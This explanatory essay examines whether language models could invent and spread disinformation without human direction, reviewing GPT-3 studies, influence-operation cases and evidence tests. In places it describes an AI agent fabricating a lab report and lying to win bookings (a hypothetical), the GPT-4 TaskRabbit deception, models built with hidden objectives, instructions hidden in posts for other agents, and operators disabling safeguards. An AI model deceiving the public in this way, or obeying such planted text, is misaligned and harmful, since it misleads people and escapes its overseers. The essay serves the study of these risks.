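# Could a language model create and spread disinformation without human direction?

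## What would count as a language model spreading disinformation on its own?

Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads to deceive others. Until recently, people had to decide what an audience should believe, make up a story, write it and spread it themselves. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do the writing, and software that connects them to social media accounts can do much of the posting and replying. People disagree about whether such a system could invent and spread a false story with "no person directing it", often because they mean different things by that phrase.

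### Models, agents and kinds of falsehood

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that the models researchers test do nothing until something prompts them.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and accounts so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, sets the schedule and determines which actions the model may take. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network using a typical arrangement, in which each agent had a persona, a memory of its past interactions and a choice between posting, commenting, re-sharing and following.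 People write scaffolds, so an agent may post every hour, day and night, only because someone set a timer. Some models run only on their developers' servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run it privately and modify it, including by removing its safeguards.

Misinformation is also false, but whoever spreads it does not mean to deceive. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* uses intent to harm instead, defining disinformation as falsehoods that people knowingly share to cause harm and misinformation as falsehoods shared without that intent. Intent to deceive is the more useful criterion here, because a system might deceive people to meet a sales target without meaning to harm them.

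Models also make ordinary factual errors, which researchers call hallucinations. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes these as content that is factually unsupported, internally inconsistent or at odds with the available evidence. A model that confidently gives the wrong date for a treaty has hallucinated. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates this from lying with two formulas. On simple factual questions, P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth), the chance that the answer is wrong. On questions the model can answer correctly, P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent), the chance that it gives a wrong answer once it has a reason to. In the experiments, the researchers supplied this "intent" through a prompt that either told the model to mislead or cast it as, say, a salesperson who must sell no matter what.

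A narrative is a storyline that many separate messages support, such as "vaccines do more harm than the diseases they prevent". It outlasts any one post because it doesn't depend on a single message, and some of the messages may even be true. Repeated talking points, hashtags and slogans also make it look as though many people have reached the same view independently. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run influence campaigns, therefore evaluates each campaign from start to finish. It compares how far opinions shift in a simulated population with and without the campaign. Writing one convincing false post doesn't show that a model can run such a campaign.

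An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what an audience believes or does. Its operators first study what people in the audience already fear, whom they trust and where they talk. They then choose a narrative, acquire accounts, give them plausible identities, and write and publish the material. They answer people who respond and use some accounts to make others look popular, while trying throughout to keep the platforms from noticing. Then they look at what caught on, drop what did not, and adjust. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) divide such operations into ten phases in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, and note that not every operation includes every step. They deliberately leave out an operation's strategic goal, because investigators can observe accounts and posts but can only hypothesise about a goal.

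### Four decisions

"Human direction" covers at least four decisions: what change in belief or behaviour the campaign should produce, what false claim to invent, which individual actions to take (what to post, from which account, and in reply to whom), and, throughout the campaign, whether to continue or stop. A person can make all four decisions or leave some to the model.

In a **human-machine team**, a person writes the instructions and selects the output, and a model writes the text. Suppose a man in Eastmere wants the mayor to lose the next election. He makes up a story that solvent from a closed factory has leaked into the reservoir and that the council knows about it. He asks a model for forty complaints from worried residents, picks ten, and posts them himself under false names. When one draws a lot of replies, he asks the model for more like it. He stops after the vote. The man decides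 everything except the wording. Researchers at Georgetown University studied this kind of arrangement in 2021, when they tested GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks.

In a **delegated campaign**, a person sets the aim and the system chooses the narrative, the posts and the changes of tactics. Here the same man gives an agent one instruction, to turn Eastmere against its mayor before the vote, and then goes on holiday. The agent reads complaints about the taste of the water on local forums, invents the solvent story and posts it in several voices. When readers laugh at the reservoir version, it switches to one about a laboratory test that the council has hidden. The man may not know about the solvent story until a neighbour mentions it, but he chose the purpose and can still switch the agent off.

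In an **undirected campaign**, the system itself forms the aim to deceive, without anyone asking it to. Suppose a company that sells water filters instructs an agent to get more people in Eastmere to book a home visit. The agent has the water utility's test results in its files, all of them within legal limits. It posts that the tests failed, fabricates a laboratory report to match, and repeats the story from several accounts. It keeps going because bookings rise, and the company's staff see the bookings but not the posts.

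| Decision | Human-machine team | Delegated campaign | Undirected campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the purpose? | Person | Person | System |
| Who invents the false claim? | Person, sometimes from a model's drafts | System | System |
| Who chooses each action? | Person | System | System |
| Who decides to continue or stop? | Person | System day to day; the person can end it | System, until somebody notices |

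The filter company did give its agent a task, but that alone doesn't make the campaign delegated. That depends on whether anybody in the chain of requests behind the campaign wanted people deceived. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, and allows the user to be another AI system. A chain of such requests will normally lead back to a person who wanted something, so if any instruction were enough to make a campaign delegated, hardly any campaign would count as undirected.

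It is also not unusual for an agent with an innocent task to adopt a goal nobody gave it. Summerfield and colleagues give the harmless example of an agent solving a coding problem, which may decide on its own to download a software library because that helps. In an undirected disinformation campaign, the agent would likewise decide on its own to spread a lie because that helped with its task.

The case would be less clear if the filter company had told its agent to get bookings "at any cost", or had mentioned that frightened customers book more visits, because the company would then have partly chosen the purpose. Summerfield and colleagues raise a similar objection to experiments on AI scheming, in which the prompt often tells the model to reach its goal at all costs and leaves an unethical route open. A model that takes that route may be scheming or just following instructions, and researchers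 cannot tell which from such an experiment.

The distinction between delegated and undirected campaigns corresponds to an older one between capability, which is what a system can do when someone makes it try, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. A delegated campaign demonstrates only capability, and a model that runs one flawlessly may never start one itself. Conversely, a model with a marked tendency to make things up might lack the skill to sustain a false story for a week.

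People have mistaken human-directed behavior for a model acting on its own before. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, and had posed as a blind person to do it. The story spread as one about a machine that lied to get its way. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which most retellings left out. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lie was the model's idea.

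### What "autonomous" means in the headlines

Headlines about autonomous disinformation nearly always concern delegated campaigns, which people decide to start and then hand to a model. *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, a New York Times report reprinted by The Indian Express, cites officials and security researchers who said that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns had state backing and that two others traced back to private companies in Israel. In most cases, they said, the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. The Israeli news site ynet called the campaigns completely autonomous in *The "Bot Armies" of Iran and China*. It also reported that Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, said the model picked the topics and texts with no direct human involvement, on accounts the company had bought. He described the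 project as a research experiment, not an influence campaign, but even by his account the company decided to start it.

Orlando and colleagues similarly write that their agents coordinated "without human intervention". This is accurate for individual actions, since nobody told the agents what to post or whom to support on a given turn. But the prompts instructed ten of the fifty agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. As The Washington Times (2026) noted in its coverage of the study, a person must still set the goal and assemble the team. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) include "minimal human oversight" in their definition of a malicious swarm, but then describe a single adversary who operates thousands of AI personas.

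On formal scales of autonomy, too, a system can reach the highest level while carrying out a person's request. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) grades influence operations as manual, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. The highest grade goes to systems that continuously improve their own narratives, tactics and personas, regardless of who wanted the campaign. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but the agent is still working on that person's request. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because a very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy. "Fully autonomous" may therefore describe how an operator configured a system more than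 how capable it is.

Models have also begun to help with planning. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. Drafting a doctrine comes close to choosing a purpose, but these people were already working as propagandists when they turned to Claude.

The headlines are broadly accurate. A disinformation campaign can now run without a large staff, which is new and reasonable to worry about. But this is a change in how much labour a deceiver needs, and readers would be wrong to conclude that software has begun deceiving the public of its own accord.

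### Can a system intend to deceive?

Disinformation is content that someone spreads to deceive, and a campaign that no human directs still needs an aim. Both seem to require intent, and researchers disagree about whether a model can have any.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, sets out the main positions. The intentionalist view defines deception as a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something false, while the functional view defines it by the effect of the behaviour, regardless of what lies behind it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopts the functional view for AI because it doesn't require ascribing intent to a machine. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also takes the functional view, using a definition from the study of animals in which deception is a misrepresentation that can cause some behaviour in the recipient, typically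 to the deceiver's benefit.

This is too broad, because it would include a stick insect, which deceives birds by looking like a twig. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) ranks the insect lowest, below conditioned responses, such as a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. It ranks highest the poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. To tell the dog from the poker player, the paper suggests changing what the other party believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The Eastmere agent that dropped the reservoir story when readers laughed looks more like the poker player, but a scaffold that only ranked posts by the replies they got could have produced the same switch.

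Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is spreading disinformation on its own. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a possible security breach from the President. The model lied to the President, but it included stage directions about posture and a steady voice, as a novelist would, so it is hard to say that it was trying to fool anyone. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose violence on stage is weak evidence of how they behave at home. They also recall the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which trainers unknowingly cued the signs that they then took for conversation.

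Intent isn't a clear test of disinformation for people either. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) point to sincere believers who spread conspiracy stories that benefit their own group. These believers don't intend to deceive, but some philosophers would still call their stories disinformation.

A test based only on behaviour avoids most of this. A system is spreading disinformation if it asserts what its own records show to be false, or invents evidence, in a way that serves a goal. The part about records follows *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two kinds of knowing falsehood. A contextual falsehood contradicts something established in the transcript, such as a tool's result, so anyone with the transcript can spot it. An introspective falsehood, such as a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, can be identified only with further knowledge of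 what the model believes. The test needs only the contextual kind.

The filter company's agent easily meets this definition. It had the clean results in its files, but it posted the opposite and forged a report to get bookings. If it had misread a unit in the utility's table and posted a warning by mistake, the same false story would have reached the same people, but as misinformation. If someone had asked it for a short story about a poisoned town, many of the sentences would have been false, but no goal would have depended on anyone believing them.

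The test has gaps. It misses statements that are true but misleading, which Hollinsworth and colleagues also set aside. A campaign could be quite effective with a genuine photograph of a pipe repair and a leading question. Records can also be false. If the man in Eastmere had slipped a forged laboratory report into the agent's files and the agent had repeated it, the man would be the deceiver.

False identities cause the opposite problem, because they make almost any covert campaign meet the test, even one whose claims about the water are true. An agent that posts as a mother of two in Eastmere is asserting something that its own instructions contradict. The test can show that a system deceived people, but not whether anyone wanted it to. Establishing that requires the system's instructions, which are usually held by whoever ran it.

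## What did the GPT-3 studies find, and what did people still do in them?

Much of the early research on language models and disinformation used GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in 2020. GPT-3 could continue almost any text a person gave it, often fluently, but it had no accounts and could not post anything, so the researchers who tested it were studying human-machine teams. Models have become far more capable since, but these studies still show unusually clearly which tasks people did themselves.

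Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova published the broadest of the GPT-3 studies, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in May 2021. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and OpenAI gave them free access to GPT-3, which was not yet open to the public. They asked whether automation could produce the content for a disinformation campaign, a much narrower question than whether it could run one. They divided the work into six tasks: reiteration, elaboration, manipulation, seeding, wedging and persuasion.

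### What GPT-3 could write

GPT-3 did best at narrative reiteration, writing many short messages that push the same theme. The researchers gave it a set of tweets denying climate change and it wrote similar ones, including one that called climate change "the new communism". CSET concluded that GPT-3 excelled at this with little human involvement, but people had still picked the theme and the examples. Tweets are also so short that the text had little room to go off topic.

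GPT-3 did worse on longer texts. To test narrative elaboration, the researchers gave it a headline from The New York Times, The Epoch Times or China's Global Times and had it write an article that suited that outlet. They scored the articles with a classifier, a program they had built to judge which outlet a text resembled. GPT-3 scored only 52% on The New York Times.

The team fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, by training it a little further on examples of the desired output, and this helped considerably. Lohn said in Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) that a much smaller dataset and half an hour of training had turned it into "a New York Times writer". But the classifier measured only whether an article resembled its outlet's articles, not whether it would convince readers.

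Narrative manipulation meant rewriting a real news story so that it pointed to a different conclusion. In *Disinformation at Scale*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Lohn and Musser (2021) showed GPT-3's rewrite of an Associated Press report on the storming of the US Capitol. According to the original, Donald Trump had not asked his supporters to disperse. GPT-3's version had the headline "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed" and described a saddened president who wanted everyone to be peaceful.

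The researchers also showed Georgetown students 20 rewritten versions of an Associated Press article, some left-leaning and some right-leaning. According to Threatpost, at least one student believed 11 of the 20 were authentic. This is a weak test, because one credulous reader is enough to produce that result, and CSET acknowledged that this part of the study was small.

Narrative wedging targets members of a particular group, often a racial or religious one, with messages meant to deepen a division or get the group to act. Threatpost quoted a GPT-3 tweet telling Christians that voting saves nobody's soul. CSET found that a human-machine team could write credible messages of this kind in minutes, and that GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language in them. The researchers chose the groups and the effect they wanted. "Credible" is a judgement about the writing, and doesn't show that the messages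 would have kept any Christian from voting.

### Could it invent a narrative?

Narrative seeding comes closest to inventing a false story. CSET defined it as devising new narratives that could form the basis of a conspiracy theory, and used QAnon as the example. QAnon is an American conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous posts by "Q", who claimed to be a government insider. Q wrote short, leading questions and left followers to work out the answers.

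The researchers gave GPT-3 some posts in this style and it produced new ones. One output that Lohn and Musser showed contains questions about why somebody travelled to a certain country, what that country exports and where the biggest donations come from, followed by names and one-word accusations. The imitation is good, but the hidden crimes, the powerful culprits and the promise of revenge were already part of QAnon, so GPT-3 was adding an episode to an existing narrative. CSET's summary makes a similarly modest claim, that GPT-3 "easily mimics the writing style of QAnon" and could probably do the same for other conspiracy theories.

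Q's style also suits a model that loses focus. CSET noted that GPT-3's lack of focus and tendency towards extreme views matter less in disinformation than elsewhere, and this is especially true of Q, whose readers expect fragments and enjoy connecting them. The story about solvent in Eastmere's reservoir would be harder, because it needs a factory, a date, a leak and a cover-up that still fit together after a sceptical neighbour has asked three questions. The seeding test didn't require that kind of consistency.

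People supplied the starting material in the team's demonstrations too. The team built Twodder, a mock social network with no members of the public on it, where GPT-3 wrote the posts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the team first loaded it with five QAnon-related conspiracy tweets about the US presidential election and the names of a few states. This gave GPT-3 a narrative to continue.

Vice reported that the researchers did not test the QAnon imitations on the public, for ethical reasons, and CSET described the likely response of potential followers as unclear. The decision was surely right, since a test would have meant releasing a new conspiracy theory to see whether it caught on. But the most important part of seeding remains untested, because a conspiracy theory succeeds when other people repeat it, argue over it and add to it, and a researcher can't judge that by reading the first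 post.

The researchers did suggest one way around the problem. GPT-3 could write many narratives, "perhaps increasing the odds that one of them will go viral". If so, an operator would need less judgement about what an audience will believe, because trying many narratives would partly make up for not knowing which would succeed. This is plausible, but in 2021 it was a guess.

### Did it change anyone's mind?

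For the sixth task, narrative persuasion, the CSET researchers did measure how people responded. GPT-3 wrote short messages for and against two US policies, withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and people chose which messages survey respondents would see. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five of the messages. The messages about Afghanistan also shifted opinion.

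The doubling became the study's most quoted result, but it is a relative figure, and a small minority can double and still be a small minority. The messages were also mostly arguments, with few invented facts. One that Lohn and Musser showed called sanctions "senseless self-harm" that would make it harder to work with China on climate change, a view many people sincerely hold. The survey is good evidence that GPT-3 could argue a side once somebody had picked its best attempts, but it doesn't show how the rest of its messages would have done.

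Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested GPT-3's articles both with and without human selection. They started from six propaganda articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One alleged that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to show the style and structure. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded outputs that were too short or too long, but applied no other filter at this stage.

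In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics and said how much they agreed with the main point of each. Respondents gave their opinions on the other four topics without reading anything, which provided the baseline.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with its main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
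| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a prompt that a fluent English speaker had edited | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles per topic from the edited prompt | 52.7% |

Without any selection, GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about five-sixths of the 23-point increase from the original propaganda. After a person read the 18 articles and removed two that never made the intended claim, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Reading 18 short articles takes perhaps half an hour, and an operator who wanted only tolerable propaganda could have skipped it.

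It isn't quite fair to compare the 52.7% with the lower figure for the professionals' propaganda, because the "best" article was the one of three that produced the most agreement in the survey itself. To pick it, a propagandist would have had to test all three on readers first, or been very good at judging which would persuade them. The original propagandists had only one article per topic in the study, and the top scorer of three also tends to owe some of its score to luck.

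Another concern for Goldstein and colleagues was that their design might have favoured GPT-3. They had told it what they took the main point to be and then measured agreement with that point, but the original articles might have been about something else. So they also asked respondents whether the articles seemed trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals. However, the originals were a modest standard, since only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy.

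They argued that their figures might understate the danger, because better models were already arriving and a campaign could show people many articles instead of one. The figures might also overstate it, because a survey puts the article in front of every respondent, whereas a propagandist has to compete for readers' attention. *Generative propaganda* later made the comparison with real-world articles from a state-backed site that had adopted AI tools.

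Goldstein and colleagues could not test whether GPT-3 can invent false claims, because propagandists in Iran or Russia had already made up the claims. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) could not test this either, because it used tweets on 11 subjects with a long history of falsehoods, among them vaccines and autism, the flat Earth, and 5G and COVID-19. The researchers asked GPT-3 for ten true and ten false tweets on each subject and collected real tweets on the same subjects from Twitter. Two of them independently judged whether each tweet was accurate. They kept only tweets on which the two agreed, with five true and five false tweets from each source on each subject, or 220 in all. In October and November 2022 they recruited people through Facebook advertisements and showed them the tweets as images under random names. 697 people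 gave usable responses.

Respondents correctly recognised 92% of the false tweets that people had written and 89% of those from GPT-3. The "(dis)" in the title rests on these three percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but the authors warned that even small differences would be in so large a sample. GPT-3 had a much clearer advantage with true tweets, which respondents recognised 84% of the time, against 72% for the human ones. The human tweets came from randomly chosen Twitter users, few of whom write for a living.

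The more durable finding may be that respondents couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. They took most tweets for human work, correctly labelling 63% of those written by people but only 37% of GPT-3's. Their confidence that they could spot AI-written text fell during the survey from 2.69 to 1.70 on a five-point scale.

Spitale and colleagues selected tweets to make sure that the false ones were false, rather than to find the most persuasive ones, as in the CSET survey. GPT-3 produced accurate tweets in 99 of 101 requests and disinformation in 80 of 102. The researchers put "disobey" in quotation marks when describing the failures to produce disinformation, and suggested that this happened because the model's training data contained a lot of text debunking certain myths, particularly the one about vaccines and autism.

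This made it hard to leave GPT-3 unattended. In a campaign against vaccines, for example, more than a fifth of its tweets might have failed to convey the false claim, and some might have corrected it. Goldstein and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with the two articles that missed their point. In both studies, human checking mattered more for making sure the output supported the campaign than for improving its style.

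### Who would run the accounts?

The CSET researchers never suggested that GPT-3 could do more than the writing in an influence operation. They compared it with the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 presidential election, in an effort that relied on hundreds of people. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the report's conclusion that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA". The researchers instead expected the staff to change, with managers instructing a machine and choosing among its outputs in place of the many people who had done the writing.

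Some press coverage made stronger claims than this. The Next Web (2021) criticized the hyperbole and insisted that GPT-3 could not dupe people on its own, "at least not today". That was right about 2021, and CSET had said much the same, but the article understates how useful such a tool can be to someone who already wants to deceive people. CSET called its own results a low-end estimate, since a government with more money and fewer scruples could probably do better.

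Lohn and Musser roughly estimated the cost of running GPT-3, assuming that the processors it needed cost about $50 an hour and that it took 50 milliseconds to write a token, which is a word or a piece of one. At that rate it would write 90,000 words, about the length of a novel, in an hour and three-quarters for $87.50. A short message of 30 tokens would take a second and a half and cost about two cents.

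They then considered an operator who wanted to supply 1% of a stream of 850 million messages a day, or 8.5 million messages. At 1.5 seconds per message, this would require nearly 150 copies of GPT-3 running around the clock, at about $65 million a year. If each account posted once an hour, the operator would also need about 350,000 accounts. A large state could afford the computing, but keeping that many fake accounts active and undetected is much harder. CSET therefore advised defenders to focus on the accounts rather than on working out who had written the text.

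Musser returned to the economics in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). The paper first calculates the savings from a model that needs no human supervision, as a simple base case. Musser thought it more likely that people would stop writing and instead review the model's output, approving or discarding it. Musser also stressed that writing may be one of the cheaper parts of an operation, compared with maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels.

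*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases in which people had already sent machine-written text to real recipients. In 2019, a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers later could not tell them from human comments. In another experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and on others there was no detectable difference.

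In the oddest case, a researcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning a freely available model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and then put more than 30,000 of the model's posts on the board. This looks closer to a model working without human direction, since few people would vet 30,000 posts one by one. But a person had decided to release it, and the training taught it to sound like 4chan, not to spread a particular story or aim for a particular change in opinion.

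The report that collected these cases is a forecast, not an experiment. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues at CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote it, drawing on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, mainly because cheaper writing would attract more propagandists and let them work at greater scale. They also expected that fewer operations would be caught through repeated text, which had been a common way to detect them.

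Of the tactics they foresaw, the personalised chatbot matters most for the question of human direction. An operator can read articles or a batch of tweets before publishing them, but cannot approve each reply from a chatbot that argues with thousands of people in real time. Leaving those replies to the chatbot would move a campaign some way from a human-machine team towards delegation to the machine.

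How far any of this would go depended on things that Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues listed as "critical unknowns":

- which new capabilities for influence would appear as a side-effect of ordinary research
- whether models built specially for propaganda would work better than general ones
- how much propagandists and others would invest in language models
- whether governments or industries would agree on norms against using models for propaganda
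- when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public

The last item was already out of date when the report came out in January 2023, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first item is the one that bears on autonomy, and the report acknowledges that such capabilities are hard to anticipate. Its example is longer persuasive writing. It does not discuss, in that passage, a model that picks its own story and manages its own accounts.

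They were also cautious about claiming that disinformation changes people's minds. Researchers usually count clicks and shares, which are weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. The report cites a study that found no substantial effect of the Internet Research Agency's accounts on the political attitudes of American Twitter users in late 2017. Replacing the agency's staff with software might therefore have saved a lot of labour without persuading many more people.

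These studies divided the work between people and models as follows. GPT-4chan appears separately because, unlike the survey experiments, it showed machine-written posts to an unsuspecting public.

| Study | Who chose the claim? | Who selected the text? | Who published it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, seeding | QAnon supplied the narrative; GPT-3 added new insinuations | Researchers chose the examples they showed | Nobody released it to test the public's response |
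| CSET, persuasion | Researchers chose the issues and the sides; GPT-3 wrote the arguments | People | Researchers, to survey respondents only |
| Goldstein and colleagues (2024) | Iranian or Russian propagandists | Nobody, apart from a length limit, in the basic version; a person in the curated one | Researchers, to survey respondents only |
| Spitale and colleagues | Researchers, from well-known falsehoods | Two of the authors, for accuracy | Researchers, to survey respondents only |
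| Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) | No experiment | No experiment | No experiment |
| GPT-4chan, as they describe it | Nobody set one; the model imitated the board | Probably nobody, post by post | The researcher who built it |

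## What evidence would show that no person directed a campaign?

The GPT-3 researchers reported who picked the claims, the examples and the final text, so readers can easily see what people did in their studies. A campaign found on a social network comes with no such report. To show that nobody directed it, an investigator would have to reconstruct how it came about, mostly from records that the public never sees.

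### Why posts are not enough

Suppose forty accounts in Eastmere start complaining about solvent in the reservoir. An opponent of the mayor may have written every complaint himself, or he may have given an AI agent a single instruction. Or a water filter company's agent may have made up the story, without being told to, to get more bookings. The posts could be identical in all three cases, so their wording alone may not show whether a person directed the campaign.

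An operator who wants to avoid blame or impress clients can also falsely claim that the software did everything. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that people could post as any agent on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Conversely, an agent can pass for a person by keeping office hours and making occasional spelling mistakes.

Li tried to use the timing of posts on Moltbook to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by people. Agents there normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so regular gaps between posts suggest software running by itself and erratic gaps suggest somebody prompting it. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average, and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Surface features of the posts, such as promotional language, had no significant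 relation to this measure. But regular timing doesn't show who chose the purpose, because an agent that posts every four hours may be carrying out an order that somebody gave it last week.

AI-written text is also weak evidence that no person directed a campaign. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every covert influence network described in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), from generating profile photos to automating the production of posts and video.

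### Five tests

Evidence that a system invented and spread a false story with no person directing it would have to answer five questions:

- **Goal:** Did the aim to deceive come from the system, according to its complete instructions and logs?
- **Claim:** Did the system invent the false claim, or had someone supplied it or already put it into circulation?
- **Chain of actions:** Did the system get from the invention to the last post without a person approving any step?
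- **Spread:** Did the story travel beyond the accounts that the system controlled?
- **Adjustment:** Did the system change its behaviour in response to how people reacted?

A delegated campaign can pass every test except the one about the goal, so that test is the most important of the five. It is also the hardest to carry out.

An agent's last prompt is not enough to establish where its goal came from. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the forum Moltbook, reports that owners write configuration files that determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. An agent with such a file might receive only a routine reminder to check the forum and still do what its owner wanted. Strangers can supply goals too. The same study describes campaigns in which people hid instructions in posts for other agents to read and follow.

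A goal can also come from training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers deliberately built models with hidden objectives to study them. Somebody with an open-weight model could do the same and then give it prompts that don't mention the objective. A complete record therefore has to include the configuration files, everything the agent read and any later training of the model.

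An investigator often needs far less evidence than this, because the record immediately shows that a person chose the purpose. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, for example, the prompts showed it.

The claim test checks whether the model invented a story or passed one on. GPT-3's imitations of QAnon would fail it, because QAnon had already supplied the plot. An investigator would search the agent's instructions and files for the claim, and then look for earlier public versions. This is much easier with a fictional town like Eastmere, because no rumour about its reservoir can be in a model's training data. But stories about poisoned water are old, so it is fairer to ask whether the details are new than whether the plot is. Outside an experiment, the search can never be complete, because a rumour may have started in a private chat group.

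A campaign can fail the claim test even if no person directed it. For example, the filter company's agent might find an old rumour about the reservoir, see from its files that the rumour is false, and spread it anyway, without being told to, to get bookings.

The chain of actions matters because approval is a form of direction. A person who reads and approves each post decides what the public sees, even if each approval takes only a second. Meta describes automated systems that work with "minimal human intervention per unit of output", but this may well be true of a campaign that a person directs closely, because one decision can govern ten thousand comments.

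People can also select a campaign after it has run. If somebody runs fifty agents and shows the public only the most interesting campaign, a person chose that campaign even though nobody approved any step within it. The log should therefore cover every run. It should also list what people did beforehand, such as buying accounts, so that readers can judge how much of the work was left to the agents.

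The tests should include whether the story spreads, because a thousand fake accounts endorsing one another's posts show only that the system can produce text. Spread requires someone outside the system to pass the story on. That person should also be independent of the campaign, which is harder to establish on a network where many of the other accounts are bots.

The adjustment test rules out a campaign that a system writes all at once and then publishes on a schedule. Its results are easy to misread because posts vary anyway, and some changes will follow a bad reception by chance. A sound check is to alter the reactions the agent receives and see whether its behaviour changes in response. Smith and colleagues suggest this method for distinguishing a bluffing poker player from a dog that has learned to whine. Nobody can do this cleanly on a real platform, so investigators have to rely on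 a series of changes that each follow a visible setback.

### Who can see what

No outside observer can apply all five tests. The table shows what each party can normally see of a campaign that uses a model hosted by its developer, such as ChatGPT.

| Test | Social media platform | Model's provider | Operator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | No | Yes, if it appears in prompts or uploads | Yes, unless it was hidden in the model or in text the agent read | No |
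| Claim | First appearance on that platform | Yes, if it passes through the model | Yes, with complete logs | First public appearance |
| Chain of actions | Hints from logins and timing | Only the steps that use the model | Yes | Hints from timing |
| Spread | Yes, on that platform | Only what is public | Partly | Only what is public |
| Adjustment | Changes, without the reasons | Yes, if reactions go back into prompts | Yes | Changes, without the reasons |

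Platforms are good at finding networks. Meta says it identified the networks in its 2026 report through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts, which are difficult to hide entirely even with AI. It removes such networks for coordinating under false identities, whatever they post. Meta can therefore shut down a campaign without learning whether a person or an agent chose the story. Published accounts of one Iranian network differ on roughly this point. Officials cited by The Indian Express credited AI agents, while Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) refers to "operators" who posed as Americans.

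The provider of a hosted model is much better placed to see a campaign's goal. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose users asked in Simplified Chinese for comments in English. One group asked for posts that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Its members also uploaded reports on their own work, which set out their objectives and their plans for keeping fake accounts active. Another group asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping. These requests and reports are clear evidence that people chose the goals.

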